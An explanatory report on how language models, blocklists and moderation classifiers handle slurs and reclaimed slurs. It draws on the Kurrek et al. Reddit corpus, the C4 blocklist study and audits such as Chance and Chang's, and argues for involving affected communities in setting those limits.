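# Involving affected communities in decisions about slurs and offensive content in language models

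## Slurs, reclaimed slurs and the points where a language model's limits are set

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and writing assistants, writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a very large collection of existing text. That collection contains slurs, so a model can produce them, and the companies that build these systems set limits on when it may. The limits are hard to set because the same word can be an insult from a stranger, a quotation in a history lesson or a term of affection between friends.

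Most of the people affected by a language model's limits have no part in setting them. A participatory approach tries to let these people help shape the definitions, data or rules, rather than only supply labels. Where they could usefully contribute depends on the kind of word and on which part of the system blocks it.

### Slurs, profanity, hate speech and offensive content

Offensive content is the broadest of these terms and covers any text likely to offend its readers. *Derogation, toxicity, and power imbalances*, from an eCampusOntario linguistics textbook, distinguishes offence, an effect on the audience, from derogation, a speaker's disparagement of someone. A person who spills coffee and shouts the profanity "Shit!" in front of a grandmother may offend her but disparages nobody. Calling someone a "jerk" is derogatory, but it condemns only that person, for something they did.

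A slur demeans people for belonging to a group. Stojnić and Lepore (2025), in *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs*, give the example of "mudblood", a fictional slur in the Harry Potter books for wizards born to non-wizard parents. "Hermione is muggle-born" reports a fact about her family, while "Hermione is a mudblood" conveys the same fact but also demeans her and other wizards like her. Writers differ on which groups count. eCampusOntario restricts the term to words against marginalised groups, reasoning that a slur draws its force from unequal power and a history of violence. Stojnić and Lepore also include words that target people for their ideology. The definition a project chooses determines which groups it would have to consult.

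Hate speech is a kind of message, while slurs are words. In *Understanding hate speech*, the United Nations applies the term to communication that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of who they are, and notes that international law has no universal definition. Hate speech can consist entirely of ordinary words, as in "I hate Japanese people", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hate Speech* entry allows for covert forms that are even less obvious. A text can also contain a slur without being hate speech, as in quotation and reclaimed use.

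### Using a word and mentioning it

In an example from eCampusOntario's *Language and offence*, "Wheat is a grain" uses the word "wheat" to talk about a plant, while "'Wheat' is related to 'white'" mentions the word to talk about the word itself. People mention slurs when they quote a politician's speech, describe the history of an insult or ask what an unfamiliar term means.

A slur can hurt even when it is only mentioned, so a rule that forbade use and allowed mention would be easy to write but would not prevent all of the hurt. Stojnić and Lepore point out that the sting survives in sentences like "'mudblood' has 8 letters", where the word isn't applied to anyone, and that words that merely sound like a slur can sting too. In 2020 a professor at the University of Southern California, explaining how Mandarin speakers fill pauses, pronounced a word that sounds like the n-word, and some students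 said that hearing it caused them pain. Stojnić and Lepore conclude that the sting comes from associations attached to a slur's sound and spelling, not its meaning.

Jeshion (2025), in *Slurs, Inflammatory Language, and the Specificity Problem*, replies that a theory need not find a single cause. She argues that the meaning of a slur explains how a speaker derogates with it, and that the word can separately call up stereotypes, add to the effects of past oppression and break a taboo. This account is more useful for writing rules because it lets a rater (a person who labels texts, for example as offensive or acceptable) judge separately whether the speaker is disparaging anyone and whether the word is painful to read regardless. An answer about history might disparage no one and still be better with the word masked, using asterisks or a form like "the n-word".

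### Two kinds of reclamation

A reclaimed slur is one that members of the targeted group use among themselves without contempt, to show pride or closeness. Jeshion (2020) argues in *Pride and Prejudiced* that there are two main kinds of reclamation, and Jusińska (2021) quotes the definitions of both in *Slur Reclamation*.

In *pride reclamation*, people use a slur while openly expressing pride in the group it targets, and they present it to the public as a fitting name. The standard example is "queer", which was a common and harmful slur in the 1980s. Activists set out to reclaim it, and at the 1990 Gay Pride parade in New York they handed out flyers headed "Queers Read This". "Queer" is now an umbrella term that outsiders may use too.

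In *insular reclamation*, members of the targeted group use the word mainly to express camaraderie in the face of oppression, and do not offer it to outsiders as a name for the group. Jeshion's main example is the n-word, and she also lists the b-word. Outsiders do not gain permission to say such a word, however common it becomes within the group.

The philosopher Bianchi's account, which Jusińska sets beside Jeshion's, suggests why the speaker's group membership matters so much. For Bianchi, a reclaiming speaker echoes the bigot's word while showing that he rejects the contempt in it. In Jusińska's example, two gay friends, Al and Bob, are talking about a new colleague, Tom, and Al uses the f-word to say he is sure Tom is gay. Al is also mocking the idea that gay people deserve contempt, and listeners can tell because he is gay himself. If a straight friend with exactly the same attitude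 made the remark, anyone who overheard it could take it as abuse.

A language model belongs to no group, so any sign that a slur in its text is used in a friendly way has to come from the scene, the characters or the request.

Reclamation is also rarely complete. People went on using "queer" as an insult while others were reclaiming it, and eCampusOntario notes that some people who were targeted with the word are not ready to embrace it. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) caution in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* that sometimes only part of a community has reclaimed a word.

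### Toxicity scores and agreement between raters

Because no company can have people review every text, raters label a sample, and engineers train a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to imitate the labels. The classifier gives each new text a toxicity score from 0 to 1, which estimates how likely people are to find the text offensive. A score of 0.9 indicates that people would very likely object to the text, but doesn't measure how much it would hurt them.

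Researchers have relied heavily on scores from Perspective, a Google service. It will stay active until December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Discourse, which makes forum software, quotes Perspective's definition of a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make a reader leave the discussion. The definition leaves out who is speaking and which group a word targets.

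A score can only be as good as the labels behind it, and raters disagree. An agreement statistic measures how far they agree beyond what chance would produce. Cohen's kappa does this for two raters:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters judge 100 posts. Both call 40 offensive and both call 30 acceptable, so observed agreement is 0.70. The first rater calls 50 posts offensive and the second calls 60 offensive. If each had assigned labels at random at those rates, both would have said "offensive" on 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 of the posts and "acceptable" on 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means full agreement.

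Krippendorff's alpha is interpreted the same way and works for any number of raters, even if some skip items. Chance and colleagues had small groups of ingroup raters (people who belong to the group a text is about) judge posts containing slurs. They report alphas of 0.15 for the f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word, all close to 0, the value expected from random ratings.

### Where a system decides

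At least six parts of a system that writes text can affect whether a slur appears, and different people control them.

| Point of decision | What someone settles there | Who normally decides |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Which texts to leave out before training | The model's maker, sometimes with a word list or classifier from elsewhere |
| Rater labels and fine-tuning | Which answers serve as good and bad examples | The maker writes the guidelines; hired raters apply them |
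| Written policy | When a slur may appear, and with what exceptions | The maker's research, policy, product and legal staff |
| Deploying company's instructions | The audience, tone and topics of one product | The company that builds the product on the model |
| Filter on outputs | The score at which the filter stops a text | The maker or the deploying company |
| User's settings | One person's preferences | The user, within the limits set by the others |

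Fine-tuning is further training of a model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In one common form, raters compare or grade a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Developers can draw on the guidelines for this work when they write their public rules. When OpenAI published the first draft of its policy, the Model Spec, Virtualization Review (2024) quoted the company as saying that parts of it drew on documentation already used for such training. *SpecEval* (2025) describes how Anthropic trains its models against a set of principles that it calls a constitution.

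The written policy is the easiest of the six for outsiders to inspect. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee may propose changes, dozens have contributed text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. OpenAI also collects public comments and reports many changes in response, though approval stays inside the company. The policy ranks its rules by authority. Users and deploying companies can switch off defaults but not hard rules.

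### One request, followed through

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot for a scene modelled on Bianchi's example, in which Al and Bob gossip about Tom and Al uses the f-word.

The first obstacle could be the choice of training data. If the developer filtered out most texts containing the f-slur, it probably discarded gay writers' dialogue along with the abuse. The model would then write the novelist a stilted scene rather than refuse. Fine-tuning could produce a refusal. If their guidelines treat every slur as a violation, raters will mark down every answer that contains one, and the model will learn to decline such requests whatever the context.

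The written policy is ambiguous. OpenAI (2025) has a hard rule in its Model Spec against "hateful content targeting protected groups" and names slurs as an instance. It allows depictions of hateful content in "critical, analytical, or otherwise educational contexts" if they do not endorse it. That list does not include fiction, although OpenAI's separate rule on erotica and gore allows for artistic contexts. One could argue that Al's remark is not hateful and so is not prohibited, or equally that the rule covers it because it names slurs without qualification. OpenAI does not mention reclaimed use in either the rule or the exception. It revised the Model Spec in August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no change to this rule, though they mention a few small edits without describing them.

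The outcome may even depend on who types the word. OpenAI tells its models to carry out limited tasks, such as translating or correcting text that a user supplies, even when they would not be allowed to write the same content from scratch. A novelist who pastes in a finished scene and asks for help with the grammar is therefore more likely to get help than one who asks the model to write the scene.

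The deploying company's instructions are the next point where limits are set. A homework helper for schools may rule out strong language altogether, and a refusal there would be unsurprising. The instructions for a publisher's writing tool might specify that its users are adult novelists, which gives the model context but cannot lift a hard rule. The user's own settings can also provide context without lifting a hard rule. A novelist could write there that he is gay and writing about gay characters, but the model could not verify this.

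If the model does write the scene, the text may still have to pass a moderation model, which flags text that breaks a policy. In *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context*, Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2022) treated a Perspective score of 0.8 as the cut-off for derogatory use (use that disparages a person or group). They also cite earlier work in which a friendly greeting containing the n-word scored above 0.9. If the same cut-off were applied to a chatbot's output, the novelist would never see a scene that scored as high as the greeting.

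These failures can look alike to a novelist using the model, but each needs a different fix from different people. A community panel could persuade a developer to rewrite its policy and see no improvement because the output filter still used the old threshold. A new policy also doesn't take effect immediately. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully follow its Model Spec, partly because training can lag behind changes to the text.

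### Over-blocking and under-blocking

A system over-blocks when it stops acceptable text and under-blocks when it lets harmful text through. Lowering the cut-off on a toxicity score from 0.8 to 0.6 blocks more abuse but also more friendly talk, and raising it blocks less of both. Reducing both errors at once requires a system that interprets context more accurately.

Over-blocking harms novelists, teachers, people who quote abuse in order to report it, and above all members of targeted groups who use reclaimed slurs. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) classes this as a quality-of-service harm, meaning that the system works worse for some groups, whose members feel shut out or must put in extra effort to get the same result. Under-blocking fits its category of representational harm, in which a system's output demeans a group. Under-blocking can also hurt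 someone who has never used the system and can't adjust its settings. In one of OpenAI's examples of a request to refuse, a user wants new ways to taunt a schoolmate for being gay.

Both errors therefore fall heavily on the same people, and a company can overlook the harm that over-blocking does to them. Kurrek and colleagues worked with 39,811 Reddit comments, each containing a slur, that human raters had sorted by use. Just over half were derogatory, 16,729 were neither derogatory nor reclaimed, 1,998 contained an unrelated word with the same spelling, such as car owners' short form of "transmission", and only 553 were reclaimed uses. The researchers had picked the forums deliberately, so these shares do not show how common each use is online. But a classifier that got all 553 reclaimed uses wrong would lose just 1.4 percentage points of accuracy on the collection, and a developer who looked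 only at accuracy could easily miss those errors.

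## Why offensive words cannot all be listed in advance

The simplest way to keep slurs out of a text is to use a blocklist, a file of unwanted words. A program checks each word of a text against the list and, if it finds a match, deletes the text, hides it or passes it to a person for review. The method is fast and inexpensive, and anyone can check why the program stopped a text. But the program matches only spelling, so whoever compiles the list has to decide in advance what each word will mean in every context.

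Matching text against a list of offensive words also involves a choice. A program that looks for whole words misses plurals and respellings unless someone lists those too. One that looks for the same letters anywhere in a text catches more of them, but it also blocks harmless words that contain those letters, such as "snigger" and the name of the English town Scunthorpe.

### From search suggestions to training data

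The best-known blocklist in language modelling is *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), which the stock-photo company Shutterstock uses to keep words out of its autocomplete suggestions and recommendations. The company decides what to include by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" It admits that the answer is subjective and varies between cultures, languages and regions, and calls the list a best guess. Wrongly listing a word does little harm in a search box, because customers can still type it in full.

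Other people then used the list for other purposes. IFTAS, a non-profit that supports moderators of independent social networks, includes it among several lists that moderators can use to flag posts and vet usernames, but warns of unintended consequences. Google researchers used it to filter the training data for the company's T5 language model. To build this dataset, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, they took a snapshot of the web from April 2019 and dropped every page that contained a word on the list. Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset* says the list has over 400 words and exists in 28 languages, including Klingon.

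In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 with and without the blocklist and compared the two. The list removed about 8% of the pages, cutting the collection from 395 million to 365 million, but 21% of the words and punctuation marks, because the removed pages were on average about three times as long as those kept. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word, so the rule probably put a court judgment at greater risk of removal than a one-line insult.

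The researchers then sorted a sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by topic. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law and politics. The list was more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The researchers also read a sample of removed pages containing "lesbian" or "gay". Most were material the list was meant to catch, but the researchers judged 22% of the pages containing "lesbian" and 36% of those containing "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating.

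Dodge and colleagues' most-quoted finding is that the list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of pages in what they call Hispanic-aligned English, against 6.2% in White-aligned English. They did not know who had written the pages. They estimated the dialect with a statistical model that other researchers had built from 60 million tweets and census data. The model may have labelled some pages African American English partly because they contained listed words, in which case part of the gap comes from the measurement.

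The list was also not the main reason C4 contains so little African American English. By the same estimate, only 0.07% of its pages are in that dialect, and undoing a 42% loss would raise the share to only roughly 0.11%. Still, the filter leaves a model with even less of the dialect to learn from, and the researchers advised against using blocklists on web text at all.

### Filters on training data since then

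Many developers now apply word lists to a page's address instead of its text. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes doing this partly to avoid the loss of legal and medical pages that Dodge and colleagues documented. Its developers banned 4.6 million web domains and scored other addresses by the words in them. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a similar step, which removed about 1% of the pool. In *FLUX* (2026), three bad-word lists for addresses together removed less than 0.1%. An address reveals little about a writer's dialect, so these filters should cause less of the kind of damage found in C4, but they don't catch abuse on ordinary websites.

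Developers who still search the text itself often tolerate a few matches. Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Device*, used the Shutterstock list for a German model but dropped a text only if more than 5 words in 1,000 were on it. This rule would keep a 2,000-word memoir that quotes abuse containing ten listed words, but drop a 20-word message between friends that contains one reclaimed slur. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's developers counted "dirty words" to find adult sites that their domain lists had missed. The developer of a Dutch model, *Fietje* (2024), still dropped every document with a listed word, and the list included "zak", which usually means "bag". He acknowledged the problem and planned a finer filter.

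Other developers use classifiers. For *Apertus* (2025), developers scored web pages in nine languages for toxicity and discarded the top 5% in each language, which removes the same share however much abuse a language's pages contain. For the Hindi corpus in *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), developers had a large language model rate documents and then trained small classifiers to imitate its ratings. For the Portuguese corpus in *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), developers moved the most toxic documents into a separate set instead of deleting them, so other people can at least inspect what the filter caught.

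Outsiders cannot tell whether harmful text was filtered out of the training data for several of the best-known models. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) read 55 technical reports and found no mention of such filtering for ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. They also ran seven filters over fresh web text. The Shutterstock list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men. Perspective removed far fewer, at nearly equal rates for the two groups (0.13% and 0.11%).

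### Where a list of words goes wrong

A better list would have avoided some of these losses. Other failures would remain however carefully someone chose the words.

Some slurs have an innocent second meaning. In *Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage*, Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2020) assembled the Reddit comments described earlier, each containing the f-word, the n-word or the t-word, a slur for transgender people. They found skateboarders who used the t-word for a ramp's transition and a commenter discussing a hill in Massachusetts whose name contains the f-word. Almost 96% of the innocent homonyms involved the t-word, and hardly any involved the n-word. Blocklists can also contain words that are not slurs. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) gives examples of news sentences that common blocklists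 would catch, including one that uses "gays" in a question about political power.

Words also vary in meaning by region and dialect, so a list compiled in one place applies local meanings to every writer. In Britain, the f-word also means a kind of meatball. In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday", yet Kurrek and colleagues cite earlier work in which the sentence scored above 0.9 for toxicity.

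People can get past a filter by changing a word's spelling. Replacing one letter with an asterisk defeats an exact match, and human readers barely notice it. Researchers also do this to be polite, so an altered spelling doesn't prove bad intent. Kurrek and colleagues gathered their comments by searching for three slurs and their plurals, so even their large collection misses comments that contain only a respelling.

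A writer can also avoid the slur by using an ordinary word in a coded sense, then claim to have meant the literal one. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, searched for everyday words that have gained a derogatory sense while keeping the old one. Their examples include "snowflake", now a political insult, and "ratchet", which some people use as a misogynistic slur. Blocking these words would also block harmless text such as weather reports and tool catalogues, but leaving them off the list would let the insults through.

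New insults appear faster than compilers can list them. "Karen" was only a first name until people began using it to mock a type of demanding woman. Franzese and colleagues started with 21,263 entries from nine existing word collections and narrowed them to 19 words with well-documented double meanings. Because every candidate came from an existing collection, their list could not include a word that no compiler had yet noticed. Classifiers also become outdated. Franzese and colleagues cite a study in which hate speech models lost more than 10 to 15% of their F1 score, a measure that accounts for both missed abuse and false alarms, when tested on text written long before or after their training data.

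Old words can also become more or less offensive over time, as "queer" did. A commenter in the Reddit collection recalls that in the 1970s and 1980s people could use the f-word against someone with no consequences. A blocklist with one entry per word cannot record these changes, which matter to a novelist writing a scene set in 1975 or a student asking about an old newspaper.

Text can also be offensive without containing an offensive word. Dodge and colleagues gave a question-answering model 294,000 questions about pairs of people from different ethnic groups. In one, the model had to choose which of two classmates, an Arab woman and a Jewish woman, was a bad driver, although nothing in the question supported either answer. Across the questions, the model tended to associate "Arab" with the negative answers. A blocklist would not help here, because it could not usefully include "Arab", "Jewish",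 "bad" or "driver".

Finally, the same sentence can be abuse from one speaker and a joke from another, and even careful human raters can misjudge a comment when they see it alone. Kurrek and colleagues took 100 comments that such raters had called derogatory, all from a parody forum for transgender people, and judged them again with the writer's history and the whole conversation in view. They changed 44 of the labels. In one comment, a transgender poster had used the t-word about their own life. A satirical forum is unusually hard to judge, so this is not an error rate for the whole collection.

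### Four labels for a comment that contains a slur

Kurrek and colleagues sorted comments under four labels to describe these differences, including "appropriative" for reclaimed use. Two raters judged each comment, and the researchers settled disagreements.

| Label | What it covers | Example | Comments | Raters disagreed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derogatory | Contempt for a person or group | "lol don't be a [f-word]" | 20,531 | 9% |
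| Appropriative | Reclaimed use by the targeted group | "get in [t-word] Formation everyone" | 553 | 68% |
| Neither | Objecting to a slur, quoting it, discussing it, recalling abuse, sarcasm | "[t-word] is a slur please don't use it" | 16,729 | 35% |
| Homonym | An unrelated word with the same spelling | "why not have a [t-word] tattoo?" (from a fan of car transmissions) | 1,998 | 32% |

The researchers distinguish the two middle labels by whether the slur keeps its power to demean. It loses that power in appropriative use but keeps it in a quotation or a recollection of abuse, even though the writer disparages no one. This is a reason for a system to treat the two differently, for instance by masking the word in a quotation but not in a reclaimed use.

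A blocklist containing the three slurs would block all 39,811 comments in this collection, including 19,280 (48%) that were not derogatory. Most of the comments containing the n-word would be blocked wrongly, since only 38% of them were derogatory. Removing the three slurs from the list would allow all 20,531 derogatory comments through. The proportions may differ in other collections, but a blocklist cannot separate derogatory uses of a word from other uses.

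A classifier can make the same mistake. When the researchers gave Perspective 100 comments from each label, reclaimed uses and comments labelled "neither" scored as high as derogatory ones. One comment, in which the writer told someone off for using the t-word, scored 0.953.

The last column of the table suggests that outside help matters most for identifying reclaimed use. Raters mostly agreed about abuse, but they disagreed on more than two thirds of the comments that were eventually labeled as reclaimed use. A developer who kept only the examples on which raters agreed would discard most of the examples of reclaimed use.

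### Giving a classifier the name of the community

In 2022 Kurrek and colleagues tested whether a classifier performs better when its input includes where a comment was posted. They trained BERT, an older language model that researchers often adapt for sorting text, to separate derogatory uses from the other three kinds. They divided the comments into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and rotated the parts until BERT had classified every comment. One version received only the comment, and another also received the name of the subreddit, the Reddit community where the comment was posted.

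| | Perspective | BERT, comment only | BERT with community name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 61.3% | 88.6% | 89.3% |
| Derogatory uses correctly flagged | 70.8% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Reclaimed uses wrongly flagged | 53.2% | 47.2% | 39.6% |
| "Neither" wrongly flagged | 53.1% | 10.3% | 9.0% |
| Homonyms wrongly flagged | 10.7% | 6.3% | 5.1% |

The researchers could not train Perspective on this collection, so the fairer comparison is between the two versions of BERT. Including the name of the community barely changed overall accuracy, but it cut false alarms on reclaimed uses from about 261 comments to 219. In one comment that was no longer wrongly flagged, a transgender writer introduced themselves with the t-word and added that "some of us are actually really cool".

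The name corrected 1,364 of BERT's errors but also introduced 1,067 new ones. Among derogatory comments, it corrected 599 errors and caused 587 new misses, so nearly all the net benefit came from fewer false alarms.

The researchers also gave the classifier the names of the five most similar communities, judged by how many commenters they shared. Supportive forums did resemble other supportive forums, and hostile forums resembled other hostile ones, but the extra names did not improve accuracy further. This may be because a small share of the communities supplied most of the comments, so the classifier could learn about those communities directly.

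Even the best version of BERT wrongly flagged about two in five reclaimed uses. It had only 553 examples to learn from, and a forum's name describes the setting without identifying the speaker, so comments from a hostile visitor and a regular member carry the same forum name. The labels also limit measured accuracy, because if raters misread a comment without its history, a classifier that classified it correctly would be marked wrong.

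A chatbot's answer is not posted in a subreddit, and a user's request often provides less context than the name of a forum with years of shared habits.

### Who has the missing information

In most of these cases, someone could have told the developer what the program lacked. Skateboarders know what they call a ramp, and members of a parody forum know who is joking. People targeted by a new insult are likely to recognise it before someone compiling a list does. Tattle, an organisation in India, has drawn up a slur list with people affected by such words. Listeners can also say whether a word hurt them, whatever the speaker knows he meant by it.

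This argument may apply only to lists and small classifiers, because a large language model has already learned such context from its training text. The results with BERT partly support this. BERT had been trained on a large amount of ordinary text before the researchers trained it on slurs. It reached 88.6% accuracy and wrongly flagged 47% of reclaimed uses. On the same comments, a simpler classifier that only weighed words and short phrases reached 80.0% accuracy and wrongly flagged 61% of reclaimed uses. Part of that difference must come from BERT's ability to process a whole sentence, but a model trained on much more text should have learned more about how people use these words.

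What a language model learns depends on its training text. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that African American Language is often both scarce and misrepresented in modern open training collections. Models also tend to treat a term that is offensive now as if it had always been offensive, which is why Franzese and colleagues had to hide each word from their language model and give it only the dictionary definitions.

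A recent audit suggests that a system can read more text and still behave like a blocklist. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested three moderation models, each built on a language model of about 8 billion parameters, small by current standards. Two models' decisions agreed with the Shutterstock list with a kappa of about 0.50, and the third's with a kappa of 0.25. Some of that overlap is legitimate, since the list and the models' policies both target sexual content. Differences in flagging rates by gender identity are harder to justify. Among sentences that at least one training-data filter had flagged, one model, Qwen3Guard, flagged 68% of those mentioning transgender people and 44% of those mentioning cisgender people.

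Two human raters then read 500 sentences and would have kept 91.3% of what the moderation models flagged. One sentence they would have kept compared a fictional drag queen with the late activist Sylvia Rivera. Stranisci and colleagues chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and both raters were linguistics students, so the figure is not a general error rate. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that a model applies whatever context it has learned. Larger models may do so more reliably, but a developer can find out only by testing them.

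More knowledge would still leave two gaps. A model cannot learn from its training text who is typing or how that person's friends talk. It also cannot learn from usage alone what a community wants from a machine. Even if the training text includes gay friends using the f-slur affectionately, that does not settle whether gay people want a chatbot to write the word for a stranger or mask it.

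## Measuring how a model treats slurs before and after a change

An audit tests how a system treats a fixed set of texts. A developer who changes a model on a community's advice needs to run the same audit before and after the change to know whether the advice made a difference. Most published audits test whether a system can sort posts correctly, and very few test what a model writes.

### How to run an audit

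1. Collect real uses of each term, including friendly, hostile and quoted ones. Each slur needs a sample of its own, and small samples give rough answers. If a system blocks half of 60 reclaimed posts, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way.
2. Ask members of the targeted group to label the posts, with separate questions for separate judgements. Chance and colleagues asked whether a use was derogatory and also whether the text was hate speech, because people who agree about a writer's intent may still disagree about what a system should flag.
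3. Put each post to the system several times, and record the version and settings. A language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions.
4. Compare the system's answers with the labels, counting over-blocking and under-blocking separately.
5. Break the results down by term and by group. A good average can hide a system that fails on one word.
6. After the change, run the same posts again and count both the errors it corrected and the new ones it introduced. Hold back some posts that the people making the change have never seen.

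A rougher method needs no labels. In *Suum Cuique*, Khalid, Rusert and Srinivasan (2022) used comments from Reddit forums to train a classifier for each of five communities to recognise how that community writes. They reasoned that people seldom say things their own community finds unacceptable, so a fair toxicity classifier should give lower scores to texts that are more typical of a community. They often found no such pattern, or the reverse. All three toxicity classifiers they tested did worst on the African American forums, and Perspective did worst on average. The method takes little effort, but it assumes that whatever is common in a forum is acceptable to the wider group.

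### Eight models and 300 posts

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, audited four moderation models and four general-purpose language models, with Perspective as an older comparison. They used 300 English posts from Chance and colleagues' collection, 100 each for the n-word, the f-word and the b-word. At least five ingroup raters had judged each post, and Chance and Chang used the majority judgment. They counted pride reclamation and insular reclamation as "reclaimed" and everything else as "derogatory". About 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed.

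Only 146 of the posts came directly from Twitter. Another 141 came from DynaHate, a collection of texts people wrote to fool a hate speech classifier. DynaHate supplied 65 of the b-word posts and 32 of the f-word posts, so a difference in results between two slurs may partly reflect where the posts came from.

The general-purpose models could directly classify a use as reclaimed or derogatory, but the researchers had to convert the outputs of most of the other systems into those categories.

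| System | What counted as "derogatory" | Notable result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Its own answer | Highest F1 of the general models |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | Its own answer | The only kappa above zero on the n-word, at 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 (Google) | Its own answer | Among the weakest until given definitions |
| WildLlama | Its own answer | Got worse when given definitions |
| Omni-Moderation (OpenAI) | Its own answer | Slightly below GPT-4o on F1 |
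| LlamaGuard 3 (Meta) | An "unsafe" flag | Often flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word |
| ShieldGemma (Google) | A violation probability above 0.5 | Largest gain from a change in its instructions |
| WildGuard (Allen Institute for AI) | A "harmful request" flag | Flagged every reclaimed use |
| Perspective (Google) | An identity-attack score of 0.7 or more | Near the bottom overall |

Across all three slurs, kappa between the systems and the raters ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. A negative kappa means a system agreed with the raters less often than expected by chance. Nearly every system scored below zero for the n-word, and agreement was highest for the b-word.

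Neither the general-purpose models nor the specialised ones had a consistent advantage, although Chance and Chang had expected the general-purpose models to do better. ShieldGemma did better than Gemma 2, the model it is built on, while Llama 3.1 and LlamaGuard 3 performed almost equally well. A platform could therefore change how many posts containing reclaimed slurs it blocks by switching supplier, without changing its rules.

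A well-worded policy did not prevent errors either. LlamaGuard 3 uses a public standard that defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes people" because of personal characteristics. Reclaimed uses of slurs do neither, but the model flagged reclaimed uses of the n-word and f-word at high rates, nearly always as hate. A community panel that reviewed only the policy might have approved it and missed these errors.

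Some systems also under-blocked. Omni-Moderation gave many derogatory uses of the b-word a hate score close to zero.

The models' explanations also differed between slurs. When models labeled a use of the f-word as reclaimed, their explanations often mentioned LGBTQ people. For uses of the n-word labeled as reclaimed, the explanations referred vaguely to "communities" and "empowerment" and rarely mentioned Black people unless the prompt told the models to assume an ingroup author. Chance and Chang say they cannot establish why the models do worst on the n-word, but the errors mainly harm Black users.

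### Why accuracy misleads

About 177 of the 300 posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that labeled every post "reclaimed" would be right on 59% of them. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation beat that figure, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt.

Kappa is 0 for this program because it agrees with the raters no more often than expected by chance. By chance, the program and the raters would both choose "reclaimed" on 1.00 × 0.59 = 0.59 of the posts and "derogatory" on 0 × 0.41 = 0. Chance agreement is therefore 0.59, the same as observed agreement.

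F1, the other measure that Chance and Chang report, does not expose it. They calculate it for reclaimed uses:

precision = correct "reclaimed" answers / all "reclaimed" answers

recall = correct "reclaimed" answers / all reclaimed posts

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score means little unless it is compared with the score of a program that ignores what the posts say. The program that always answers "reclaimed" has a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.74. ShieldGemma, which had the highest F1 of the four moderation models, reached at most 0.64.

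The percentages of reclaimed and derogatory uses that a model flags are easier to interpret than its accuracy. WildGuard flagged 100% of the reclaimed uses and almost all of the derogatory ones. These figures show that it was flagging nearly everything, which its accuracy of 37% does not.

### When "harmful" counts as "derogatory"

The weakest part of the design is how it translates outputs into judgments about slurs. WildGuard's developers built it mainly to judge whether requests to a chatbot are harmful. Chance and Chang gave it social media posts and counted "harmful" as "derogatory". But a post can use a slur affectionately and still break a rule, for example by describing sex or threatening a third person. A system that flagged such a post would count as having misread the slur, even if it had interpreted the word correctly.

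The human labels have a similar problem, because "derogatory" covers every post that the raters did not call reclaimed, including any that quote a slur or object to it. If a system correctly allowed such a post, this design could count that as a mistake. The raters' answers to a separate question about derogatory use would have made a better comparison.

Chance and Chang also say in one place that Omni-Moderation produces only scores and in another that it writes labels and explanations, so the results for Omni-Moderation need particular caution.

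Chance and Chang acknowledge that the translation simplifies what the systems do. Their figures measure over-blocking more reliably than they measure understanding. For someone whose friendly post is removed, it makes no difference which kind of harm the system wrongly detected. But a developer needs to know which mistake the system made to fix it, and a single "harmful" flag does not show that.

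### Adding definitions to the prompt

A natural remedy is to tell the model what reclamation is, which Chance and Chang tested with two prompts. The short one asked whether a slur was reclaimed or derogatory and gave no definitions. The long one defined a reclaimed use as one that conveys pride, closeness or shared identity within the group that has taken the word back, and a derogatory use as one that disparages someone or something. It also defined eight contexts in which a slur can appear, such as quotation, sarcasm and counter-speech (a reply that defends someone against abuse).

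The definitions raised F1 for GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 and lowered it for Llama 3.1 and WildLlama. When Gemma 2 changed an answer, the new answer was usually right, whereas the new answers from Llama 3.1 and WildLlama were more often wrong. A developer who tested the prompt on one model could not assume it would help another.

Unlike the short prompt, the long prompt also told the model to assume that the writer belonged to the group, as the raters had been told to do. Some of the improvement may have come from this instruction rather than from the definitions. A cleaner test would have added the instruction and the definitions one at a time.

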